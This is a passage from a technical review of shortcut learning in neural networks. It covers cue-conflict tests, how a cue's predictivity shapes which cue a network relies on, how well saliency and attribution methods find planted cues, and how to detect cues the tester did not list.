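Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference order in their card-sorting test by complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that can compute a cue. Their stand-in for it is the network size needed to learn each cue. Scale took about 4,600 parameters and shape about 17,600, which puts both between colour and orientation and matches the preference order. The link to training comes from earlier theory: if someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most about

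2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is its complexity and a and b are constants. Simple rules should then occupy much more of the space of possible weights, and training should be more likely to end up at one.

To check this, the team took networks that already followed one cue, disturbed their weights by increasing amounts, and retrained them on the fully ambiguous images. Networks that followed colour returned to it even after large disturbances. The others drifted towards colour, though reliance on shape lasted longer than reliance on scale, which lasted longer than reliance on orientation. The preference test put shape and scale in the opposite order, so the amount of space is a better explanation for why colour ranks first than for the whole ranking. With only four cues, even a match between the two rankings would be modest evidence.

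Speed of learning supports the same conclusion. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, found that small networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn a pattern of dots but about 849 to learn a code made of crosses and plus signs. After training on images with both, a typical network scored 96% on patterns alone and 33%, or chance, on symbols alone. When they made the pattern wrong in 23% of the training images, a network of the same size scored 77% on patterns and 85% on symbols, so the networks could evidently learn the harder cue when the easier one wasn't sufficient.

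Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine complexity and predictivity in one formula. They treat learning as compression, where the total cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

and N is the number of training examples. A complex rule pays off once its savings on the labels cover its higher fixed cost. For example, a cue that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits per label, and one that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72. If the better cue costs 500 bits more to describe, it wins only after about 2,000 examples. Hermann and Lampinen trained on 256, so by this account their easy cue should win if the hard one costs more than about 65 extra bits.

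Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with a colour and a watermark. They varied how predictive the cues were and how many watermarks the network had to memorise. The N at which the formula predicts a switch correlated at 0.976 with the N at which networks actually switched. The theory also implies that more data can make things worse, because a large enough dataset makes it worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that fails elsewhere. However, the team estimated a rule's description length from how quickly a network learns it, so the formula predicts when the switch will occur but doesn't explain why some cues are quick to learn.

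A network's design can change which cue it relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, and found that different activation functions (the formulas applied by each unit) could steer a network towards either half. The paper concludes that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not inevitably produce a preference for simple cues. How easy a cue is therefore depends on the kind of network, and a ranking measured on one design may not hold for another.

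### Changing how often a cue is right

The most direct way to separate predictivity from preference is to train many models on datasets that differ only in how often one cue matches the label. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* does this by laying a texture over each photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. The label is always the object in the photograph. The table gives results for classifiers fitted to fixed networks and for networks trained from scratch.

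| Texture matches the label in training | Fixed networks: object / texture answers | Trained from scratch: object / texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% / 4.9% | 30.5% / 6.8% |
| 25% | 55.2% / 9.9% | 24.3% / 29.0% |
| 50% | 50.8% / 18.3% | 15.4% / 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 8.8% / 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% / 85.5% | 0% / 100% |

All these answers are on conflict items. A texture answer is not necessarily an error of preference, even though the object was always right in training. The networks trained from scratch recognised only about 30% of objects even when texture was useless. For such a network, a texture that is right half the time is a better guide than the object, and its 56% of texture answers may be roughly what the training data and its ability to recognise objects support. The fixed networks recognised objects better and followed texture much less at the same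 match rates.

The order of training also matters. The researchers further trained the networks from the first row on images in which texture always matched the label. Texture answers rose from 7% to 83% after one pass through the data and to 100% after 48 passes. A match rate from early training is therefore weak evidence about a model that has since gone through another stage.

Language models show a similar but steeper rise. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with a note, "(Reward: 5)", beside one option. The training answer was always correct. When the note had always marked the correct option in training, moving it to a wrong option made the models choose that option on 97% to 100% of common-sense questions. Without the note, they still answered 72% to 78% correctly on average. Replacing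 "Reward" with a made-up word produced an equally strong effect.

The researchers then varied how often the note was right, using mathematics questions. The models began to rely heavily on the note when it was right roughly 86% to 94% of the time. Jia and Wu suggest that following the note may be a simpler rule than solving the problem, but say they have not tested this. Another possibility is that the models relied on whichever was more accurate, the note or their own work, as with the photographs. Models trained with a note that was right only half the time solved 81% to 87% of the questions without it, so the switch came at about the point where the note became more reliable than the model's own work.

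*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a threshold in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. When a tag in the prompt coincided with the use of a search tool in 80% or more of the training tasks containing the tag, models started searching on mathematics tasks merely because the tag was there. At 70% or less, they mostly did not. The gap between this threshold and Jia and Wu's is a reason not to treat any particular match rate as safe. Adding a few counterexamples, as in the inoculation of text classifiers, also tests how reliance on a cue depends on the match rate, but over a much narrower range.

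### What to report with a preference

A report of a conflict test should state how often each cue matched the label in training and how often the cues matched each other, for every stage of training that the tester knows about. If nobody has measured these figures, the report should say that they are unknown. Jia and Wu recommend a similar audit for fine-tuning data: list the fields that a model can see, and start with those that best predict the answer. The figures determine how far the conclusion can go when a model follows cue A over cue B:

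| What the training data were like | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| A and B equally predictive by design | This kind of learner prefers A, if it can also learn B |
| A less predictive than B | The learner relies on A more than the data justify, if it reads B well enough |
| A more predictive than B | Nothing about bias, unless reliance on A exceeds that of an optimal classifier |
| Unknown | This trained model follows A, for reasons the test cannot show |

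The networks in the original shape and texture test belong in the last row because ImageNet's cue correlations are unknown. BagNets provide partial evidence about those correlations, since they do well on ImageNet photographs using only small patches. Small patterns are evidently very predictive in that dataset, so a network that relies on them may have learned what the data supported. Calling the network biased would require knowing how well a model does when it can use only overall shape.

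## How saliency and attribution methods do when the cue is known

Conflict tests and suppression tests both require the tester to make new inputs. An *attribution method* works on an ordinary input and scores each part of it, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to the model's prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap called a *saliency map*. If the map for the pneumonia detector highlighted the metal token, a radiologist could spot the problem without a special test set.

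Saliency and attribution maps help only if they highlight what the network uses. To check this, researchers plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the network relies on it, and see whether the map highlights it.

### Four scores for one X-ray

Suppose a simplified detector calculates a score for pneumonia from the strength of a token, t, and the strength of a shadow on the lung, s, each between 0 and 1:

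score = 2t + s + ts

An X-ray with both features at full strength scores 4, and one with neither scores 0. Four common methods divide the credit for the 4 points differently.

| Method | What it does | Token | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly | 3 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights each filter's response map by that filter's average gradient, adds up the maps and keeps the positive part | 3 | 2 (up to scale) |
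| LIME | Hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores | 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 |
| SHAP | Adds the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the score | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The gradient for the token is 3 because the shadow is already there, so a stronger token raises both the first and the last term. SHAP averages the token's effect with and without the shadow. Adding the token first raises the score from 0 to 2, and adding it after the shadow raises it from 1 to 4, so the average is 2.5. LIME's result depends on how heavily it weights copies that closely resemble the original. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. In a typical ResNet, this layer divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid, so the maps are coarse.

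The methods can also disagree completely. If the detector gave 1 point to any X-ray with a token, a shadow or both, a slight change to an X-ray with both would not change the score. The gradients for both regions would therefore be zero, while SHAP would give each region half a point. Both calculations are correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that each method has an exact mathematical meaning, but that calling a feature "important" on that basis needs evidence.

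### Where, but not what

Even a perfect saliency map can't always distinguish reliance on shape, texture or colour, because these features can occupy the same pixels. Suppose three networks learned the toy problem of squares and circles, one by size, one by colour and one by shape. Given a large red square, all three maps would highlight the square because each network depends on it. The shape network's map might concentrate on the outline, but a network also needs the outline to judge size.

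Some methods try to identify which feature a classifier relies on, not just its location. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) scores kinds of visual structure, such as elongated or circular forms of a certain scale, rather than pixels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a method that produces a separate heatmap for each internal feature of a network, which a person then interprets using example images. Such methods can identify only the cues their vocabulary covers, so one that scores only geometric forms cannot identify colour.

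A saliency map is much more informative when the tester changes one cue and draws the map again. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) shows heatmaps for the word "carrot" in a model that matches images to descriptions. With the description "an orange carrot", the heatmap highlighted the carrot, but with "a purple carrot", it shifted to an eggplant in the same picture. Either map alone would show only a location. Comparing them shows that the model relied on colour, because the second description put the colour and the noun in conflict.

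A correct map also can't show whether the highlighted feature is legitimate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Their saliency maps highlighted both lung tissue and the markers that label the patient's left and right sides. Nothing in the maps distinguished the two kinds of evidence. To identify the markers as a shortcut, someone had to know about lungs or find X-rays in which the markers were no longer correlated with the disease.

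### A training set that leaves no choice

Zhou and colleagues built training sets in which an accurate network has to use a planted artefact:

1. They took photographs of two similar bird species and flipped each label with a probability of one half. After this, nothing in the original photographs predicted the label better than chance.
2. They altered part of every photograph whose new label was positive and left the others unchanged. The alteration was a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark.
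3. They trained a ResNet-34 from scratch. If it scored far above 50% on new photographs, it must have used the alteration.

They repeated this with 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the region that the alteration could affect. The measure was

attribution share = Σ |score| inside the region / Σ |score| over the whole image

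SHAP did best of the five methods tested. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there, so SHAP's maps contained some information. Pixels inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as pixels outside it. But 31% of the attribution went to pixels that could not have helped the network, and the results varied so much between kinds of alteration that a user could not rely on the average.

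The region has to include every place where an alteration could appear, because a network can also use the absence of one. If only positive images have a watermark, an empty corner is good evidence for the negative label. The maps often highlighted a watermark more reliably than the place where one was missing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for features inside a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, SHAP scored 0.79 at picking out the features that an insertion had changed, but only 0.52 for removals.

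Zhou and colleagues then made the artefact less necessary by keeping more of the original labels. If they kept 80% of them, a network that ignored the artefact could reach at most 80% accuracy. The Shapley value, the game-theory idea behind SHAP, gives a lower limit for the artefact's share of the credit. For a nearly perfect network, the artefact raises accuracy by 50 points over guessing and by at least 20 points over the original features alone, an average of at least 35. The original features add at most 30 points over guessing and nothing when the artefact is already available, an average of at most 15. The artefact should therefore get at least 35/50, or 70%, of the credit. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r, where r is the proportion of labels kept.

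SHAP's maps clearly followed this pattern only for the watermark. The comparison is slightly unfair, because SHAP divides up a single prediction, whereas the limit comes from dividing up accuracy. The other tests don't have this problem. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it must have relied more on the artefact, but the artefact's share of the attribution usually rose little or erratically. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but users most need help with artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

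### Why the labels had to be random

A saliency map can't be judged correct or incorrect until we know which feature the classifier relies on. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to a 2020 benchmark by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. In its photographs of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label. The trained network could classify by background alone, so Adebayo's team assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it also did well when shown only the animal, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

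They make a similar objection to a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim, in which the foreground object was supposed to receive high attribution because it correlated with the label. But the background predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have ignored the object. Cutting out the object doesn't fully settle whether the network used the object or the background, because the hole keeps the object's outline.

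### The decisive words in a text

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The articles were now the only clue to the label, and the network classified more than 97% of new reviews correctly.

This network used *attention*, a set of weights that control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. People often read these weights as a measure of importance. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than an even spread would have given them. Over 11 training runs, their average share was 10.3%. Their share was probably low because the network had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each word's representation, so it could get information about an article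 from the word next to it.

Rationale models did much better. In these models, a selector picks some words from the text, and a classifier sees only those words. All but one version chose the articles almost perfectly. The exception, which was set to select very few words, tended to pick the first few words of each review along with some articles.

In a harder test, the articles in one half of each review still indicated the label, while those in the other half were decoys, set at random to all "a" or all "the". The rationale models still selected almost only articles, but one version often picked decoys and missed articles that indicated the label. The design guarantees that the classifier saw the selected words, but it may not have needed all of them.

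*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a similar check, which it credits to Bastings and colleagues. The tester inserts words that give away the label, verifies that the model uses them, and sees how highly the method ranks them. Asking people to mark the important words can't replace this check, because a model may use different words than a person would.

### Looking for an unknown cue

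In practice, an engineer may not know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

They first measured whether each network had learned to use the planted cue. Their *spurious score* for a cue c that goes with class j is

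spurious score = Pr[ f(x with c added) = j, given f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f(x) is the network's answer to an image x without the cue. For example, a network might place 100 untagged hand X-rays in age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changed 90 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.90. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

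The spurious score comes from a conflict test in which the hand indicates one class and the tag indicates another. The score is the cue-choice rate for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used this behavioural test as the ground truth for grading the maps. If a tester can name a cue and insert it, they can find out whether the network follows it without drawing a map.

The maps usually highlighted the tag when a network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. The table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

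| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: normal network | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients (adds up gradients as the image fades in from black) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop (drops negative signals when calculating gradients) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

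On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps looked slightly more like the ideal tag map for normal networks than for networks that used the tag. An engineer who saw such a map could easily reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to mark.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without a tag, and concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. This evidence is harder to interpret, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, but two normal networks might differ just as much. In any case, the engineer in this scenario has only one network and cannot make the comparison.

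### Would people reject the faulty network?

The same team asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue.

Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study included explanations from TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, which the tester defines with example images, such as pictures with tags. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

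| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the network that relied on the spurious cue unless they had been warned. Among those warned, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected it. TCAV had an advantage here because the tag had already been included as one of its concepts.

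The explanations helped somewhat. People who saw any of them gave the spurious network a median rating of 2 or 3, compared with 4 in the control group. But 3 is a neutral rating, and people who saw influence functions also gave the normal network a 3. Medians on a five-point scale are also a crude measure. Among people who were warned but saw no explanation, the spurious network got a higher median than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

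### A watermark the network has no use for

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms in a larger experiment, reported in *Feature salience*. They made three training sets of cat and dog photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In the first set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help tell cats from dogs. In the third, no photograph had one.

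The networks' behaviour differed as expected. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. Networks from the first set did so 92% of the time on similar photographs, but only 79% when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Networks from the second set scored 89% on both.

The saliency maps barely differed between these two groups. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was visible. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had indicated the label in training explained only 2% to 3% when Clark and colleagues compared the first two groups. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

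They then stored dark pixels as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones. The photographs looked the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Since the result reversed with the coding of brightness, reliance on the watermark is a poor explanation for it.

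Some maps that highlighted the watermark may have been correct. A good network may need to detect a meaningless watermark to discount it. Networks trained without watermarks were also sensitive to them. Their score fell from 90% to 85% on photographs where most dogs and few cats had one. A map can therefore correctly show that the watermark affected the output, even though the network never learned it as a cue. Networks from the first set relied only partly on the watermark, because it indicated the correct class 80% of the time. A network that relied on the watermark alone might have produced more distinctive maps.

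The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) supports this last point with a network that learned to tell cars from cats when every car picture had a small white marker in one corner. The network scored 98% with the marker and 63% without it. On marked pictures, the brightest point of the map fell on the marker 96% of the time for gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean pictures, it fell on the empty corner 56% of the time for gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM. Maps can therefore work well when the network depends heavily on one small, conspicuous cue.

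Clark and colleagues also tested a cue that has no location in the image, by making many animal pictures darker and many vehicle pictures lighter. Networks trained on these pictures scored 97% on similar ones but 64% when lightness no longer indicated the class. With most of the methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on the brightness of the test picture and hardly at all on what the network had learned.

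### Newer methods against planted cues

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for classifiers that receive an image and a text. Generative models produce small, realistic edits to both until the prediction changes. The method then puts back the original image and the original text, separately and together, and measures how far each change restores the score for the original prediction. The edits also show what the prediction depended on.

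One test used two classifiers, one that relied only on a number in the image and one that relied only on a number in the text. The method named the right source for all 100 inputs with both classifiers. Several older methods did worse than chance on one of the two. Multiplying gradients by pixel or word values named the right source only 12% of the time for the text classifier, and MM-SHAP, a method built for this purpose, did so 28% of the time for the image classifier.

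The researchers also planted markers in pictures of digits and in chest X-rays. To make sure that the classifiers relied on the markers, they kept only test inputs on which the prediction followed the marker against the other evidence, so conflict items again supplied the ground truth. They measured the overlap between the true and the highlighted region, divided by the total area of the two together:

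| Method | Marker on digits | Marker on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Gradient times input | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The improvement is large, but the test pools were small, with at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. The method flags predictions that depend on the image or the text in an unusual way, so it suits rare markers like these, which appeared in only 2% of the digit pictures and 6% of the X-ray studies. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss a common shortcut because it could look typical. The method also takes 45 to 71 seconds per input.

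In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) score named concepts instead of pixels. Their method finds the part of an image that shows a concept, such as a smile, hides it, and records how much the predicted probability changes. This is in effect a small suppression test on each image. To check the method, they trained networks on images with a coloured block that revealed the class, and varied the share of images with the block from none to all. The more a network relied on the block, the lower the scores of ordinary concepts should have been. The correlation between these scores and how well the networks performed without the block was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. For TCAV it was 0.27 and −0.42.

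This test did not measure whether the method could find the block itself, so a method could pass by giving lower scores to everything when a network had learned less about faces. Tokas and colleagues also note that their method can't handle concepts such as lighting, because there is no region to hide.

An attribution map can improve while the network stays much the same, so judging repairs by their maps can favour the less effective one. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted a coloured patch, a background or a colour cast as a cue in pictures of clothing, then tried to train networks not to rely on it. Penalising attribution outside the garment raised the garment's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the cue by at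 most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the garment alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

### What a map can do that a conflict test can't

A conflict test produces a rate over many constructed inputs, so it can't explain why a detector flagged one particular patient's X-ray, which attribution methods are at least meant to do. Attribution methods also work on natural inputs for which nobody could build a realistic conflict, and they don't require a list of candidate cues. But LIME and SHAP also run the model on altered copies of the input with parts hidden or replaced, and these copies can be as unnatural as any conflict image.

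Conflict items can sometimes be found in existing data too. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by searching the training data for texts that contain a suspected cue but have a label that contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. This cannot work when the cue always matches the label, because the data then contains no such texts.

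Attribution also measures how much each cue contributed to a prediction, which conflict and removal tests don't. The invented network from the first section gives 3 points for red and 2 for large. If SHAP scored the cues themselves and treated a missing cue as worth zero, a large red square would get 3 for colour, 2 for size and 0 for shape. The network follows colour in every conflict, and removing either colour or size alone doesn't reduce its accuracy. All of these results are correct, but only attribution shows that size contributed to the ordinary prediction. Pixel maps can't separate the two contributions, because the colour and the size belong to the same square.

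| | Saliency map | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which parts of this input affected this prediction? | Which cue decides the answer when cues disagree? |
| Requirements | A model and one input | Candidate cues and inputs on which they conflict |
| Shape and colour of one object | Same pixels, so usually inseparable | Separable if the tester can vary each |
| Blur, lightness and other cues without a location | Poor results so far | Testable if the tester can vary them |
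| Common source of error | Conspicuous features that the model does not rely on | Unlisted or unreadable cues, and unfamiliar images |

Direct comparisons are rare. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared SpRAy, which groups saliency maps so that a person can look for suspicious patterns, with a method that uses an image generator to change features. Changing the features showed that two networks with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features. SpRAy did not find these reliably, especially when the irrelevant features usually appeared with the class, which makes a training set ambiguous.

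In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the researchers made the colour cast of tissue images correlate with the label. SpRAy missed this cue and instead grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them. The bar happened to appear in only one class, so the grouping did reveal a real correlation, though not the one the researchers had planned.

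Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using its maps to audit a model, by training a similar model that has to use a known cue and checking that the method highlights it. Because of the false alarms, it is just as necessary to test the method on a model that ignores the cue. If the two maps look alike, the auditor can't use the method to tell which kind of model is in use, and inserting the cue to see whether the answer changes is quicker and more reliable.

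## When the cue in use is not on the list

A conflict test compares only the cues the tester has listed. If a network relies on an unlisted property that occurs with a listed cue in the test images, the result will overstate the network's reliance on the listed cue.

### A clean result for the wrong cue

Suppose a training set of white-on-black drawings contains striped squares (class 1) and dotted circles (class 2), and the tester wants to know whether a network relies on shape or texture. The stripes fill more of each object with white than the dots do, so on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the striped objects have an average brightness of 50 to 70 and the dotted ones 10 to 30. The network has learned to output class 1 whenever an object's average brightness is above 40.

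The tester crosses shape and texture, using the same drawing program:

| Test item | Answer by shape | Answer by texture | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Striped circle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dotted square | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dotted circle | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cue-choice rate is 100% for texture and 0% for shape, although the network uses brightness and neither of these cues. Single-cue controls do not reveal this. The network passes the texture control because patches of stripes and dots without an outline also differ in brightness. It fails the shape control because grey squares and grey circles are equally bright. An unbiased accuracy of 1 on a cue means only that the model always gives the answer that cue would give on these images, though Scimeca and colleagues take it to mean that the model's predictions rest solely on that cue.

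Thin stripes with an average brightness of 20 and dense dots with an average of 60 would show whether the network relies on texture or brightness. The network would still classify these drawings by brightness, so the cue-choice rate for texture would fall from 100% to 0%. But a tester would draw them only after thinking of brightness as a possible cue.

### What variation within a cell can show

If a model's answer depends only on the listed cues, it should be the same for every item in a cell of the crossed design. In the test above, the network's answers are constant within each of the four cells, so this check doesn't reveal the unlisted cue. Suppose the tester varies the thickness of the stripes so that the brightness of the striped objects is spread evenly from 30 to 70. A quarter of them then fall below the network's threshold of 40 and get a different answer from the rest.

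| Cell | Answers "class 1" |
|---|---|
| Striped square | 75% |
| Striped circle | 75% |
| Dotted square | 0% |
| Dotted circle | 0% |

The cue-choice rate on the conflict items is now 87.5% for texture and 12.5% for shape. The network also labels a quarter of the striped squares "class 2", even though their shape and texture both indicate class 1. A strong preference for texture with slight use of shape, which the conflict items alone suggest, can't explain those errors. Every striped object labeled "class 2" has a brightness below 40.

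It therefore helps to keep the matched cells and record whatever is easy to measure about each item, such as brightness, size, length or source. The check also works better when unlisted properties vary at random, as they do in Scimeca and colleagues' design. If every striped object were equally bright, there would be no variation in brightness to find among them.

Some variation may be noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard result, the law of total variance, to separate the two:

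total variance = variance between items + average variance over repeats of one item

Wang applies it to whole benchmarks, but it works equally well within a cell. Suppose a language model gives answer A in 60% of its responses to the items in one cell. With A coded as 1 and any other answer as 0, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which could arise in several ways:

| Responses when the tester repeats each item | Between items | Over repeats |
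|---|---|---|
| Every item gets A 60% of the time | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% of items always get A, the rest never | 0.24 | 0 |
| Half the items get A 90% of the time, half 30% | 0.09 | 0.15 |

All the variation in the first row is noise. In the other two, something about the items affects the answer. With K repeats per item, noise alone gives the items' averages a variance of about the repeat variance divided by K, which the tester should subtract from the observed variance between items. In the first row, ten repeats would produce an apparent variance between items of 0.024.

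An ordinary image classifier has no noise of this kind, so all the variation within a cell comes from the items. That variation may still have no interesting cause, since accidents in one training run can put an image near the boundary between two classes on either side. Comparing two networks trained from different random starts helps check for this. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a chance-corrected kappa to measure how consistently two decision makers respond to individual images. If each network gives the unusual answer to a quarter of the items in a cell, they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73, which suggests that both respond to the same property of the images.

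That property may be a finer difference within a listed cue rather than an unlisted cue. For example, people in the same age band differ in age, and some dotted textures are easier to recognise than others. The tester should first check whether such differences explain the variation.

A cell in which every item gets the same answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the cell has 20 independent items, the true rate of other answers could still be as high as 14%, the upper 95% limit. With 100 items, the limit is 3%.

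Another check, which can work even when the cells are constant, is to remove all the listed cues at once and see whether accuracy falls to chance. If heavy blur removes both the outlines and the patterns, the striped objects are still brighter than the dotted ones, so the network could still tell many of them apart. Accuracy above chance would show that the list is incomplete, provided the blur has removed the listed cues. Accuracy at chance would not show that the list is complete, because the blur may have removed an unlisted cue as well.

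### The unexplained accuracy on UTKFace

Scimeca and colleagues suspected that their face photographs contained an unlisted cue. The networks classified essentially all the matched faces correctly, but none of the three listed cues (ethnicity, gender and age) was enough to explain this.

The researchers may be right, but the average scores cannot establish it. Each cue had two values, so there are eight cells, two of them matched. A network that gets the matched faces right already agrees with every cue in two cells. Suppose an unlisted cue, unrelated to the other three in the remaining six cells, decides all its answers there. It then agrees with each listed cue on half of those faces, for an unbiased accuracy of (2 + 3) / 8 = 62.5%. Rules that use only the listed cues give similar scores:

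| Rule | Matched faces correct | Unbiased accuracy for each cue | Answers within a conflict cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted cue | 100% | 62.5% | Split evenly |
| One of the listed cues, chosen differently for different faces | 100% | 66.7% | Split one third to two thirds |
| Majority vote of the listed cues | 100% | 75% | All the same |

An unequal mixture of the three cues can also reproduce the ranking that the researchers found, without a fourth cue. A network that followed ethnicity on half of the faces, gender on 30% and age on 20% would have unbiased accuracies of 75%, 65% and 60% respectively, and would classify every matched face correctly.

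Scimeca and colleagues reported an average for each cue, but results for individual cells would be much more informative. If the answers within each cell were the same, a vote among the listed cues would be enough to explain them. If the answers varied, something else about the photographs would matter, and the first thing to check would be exact age. UTKFace records ages from 0 to 116, so a tester could check whether the answers within an age band change with exact age. If exact age explained little and separately trained networks still gave the same unusual answers to the same faces, a fourth cue would become much more likely.

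The researchers also disturbed and retrained networks that followed one of the face cues, as they had done with the simple shapes. These networks did not settle clearly on any of the three cues within 50 passes through the data. The networks may have been combining the listed cues or moving towards one that was not on the list.

### Finding candidates in the data

The tester can find candidate cues by looking for anything in the training data that predicts the label but shouldn't. For the striped squares, a classifier given only each drawing's average brightness would score 100%, so the tester would know that brightness is a possible cue.

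Researchers who work with text call this a *partial-input baseline*. They remove part of every input, train a new model on what remains and test it on inputs shortened in the same way. The best-known case is SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. A model has to classify the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis) as true, false or undecided given the first (the premise). As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, the task makes no sense without the premise, so a model that succeeds with the hypothesis alone must be using accidental patterns in the data.

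Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained a model on the hypothesis alone. It scored 70.1%, compared with 88.3% for the same kind of model given both sentences. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, and the model solved 15% of the examples that it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. For instance, "The young boy is crying" is false if the last noun of the premise is "camera", probably because children in the collection who face a camera are usually smiling.

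A dataset may still contain a cue that gives away the label even if a model given only part of the input scores at chance. Feng and colleagues constructed an extreme case by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The two words identified the label only in combination. A model that saw one sentence could therefore do no better than chance, even though the code words would let a model that saw both score 100% without understanding either sentence.

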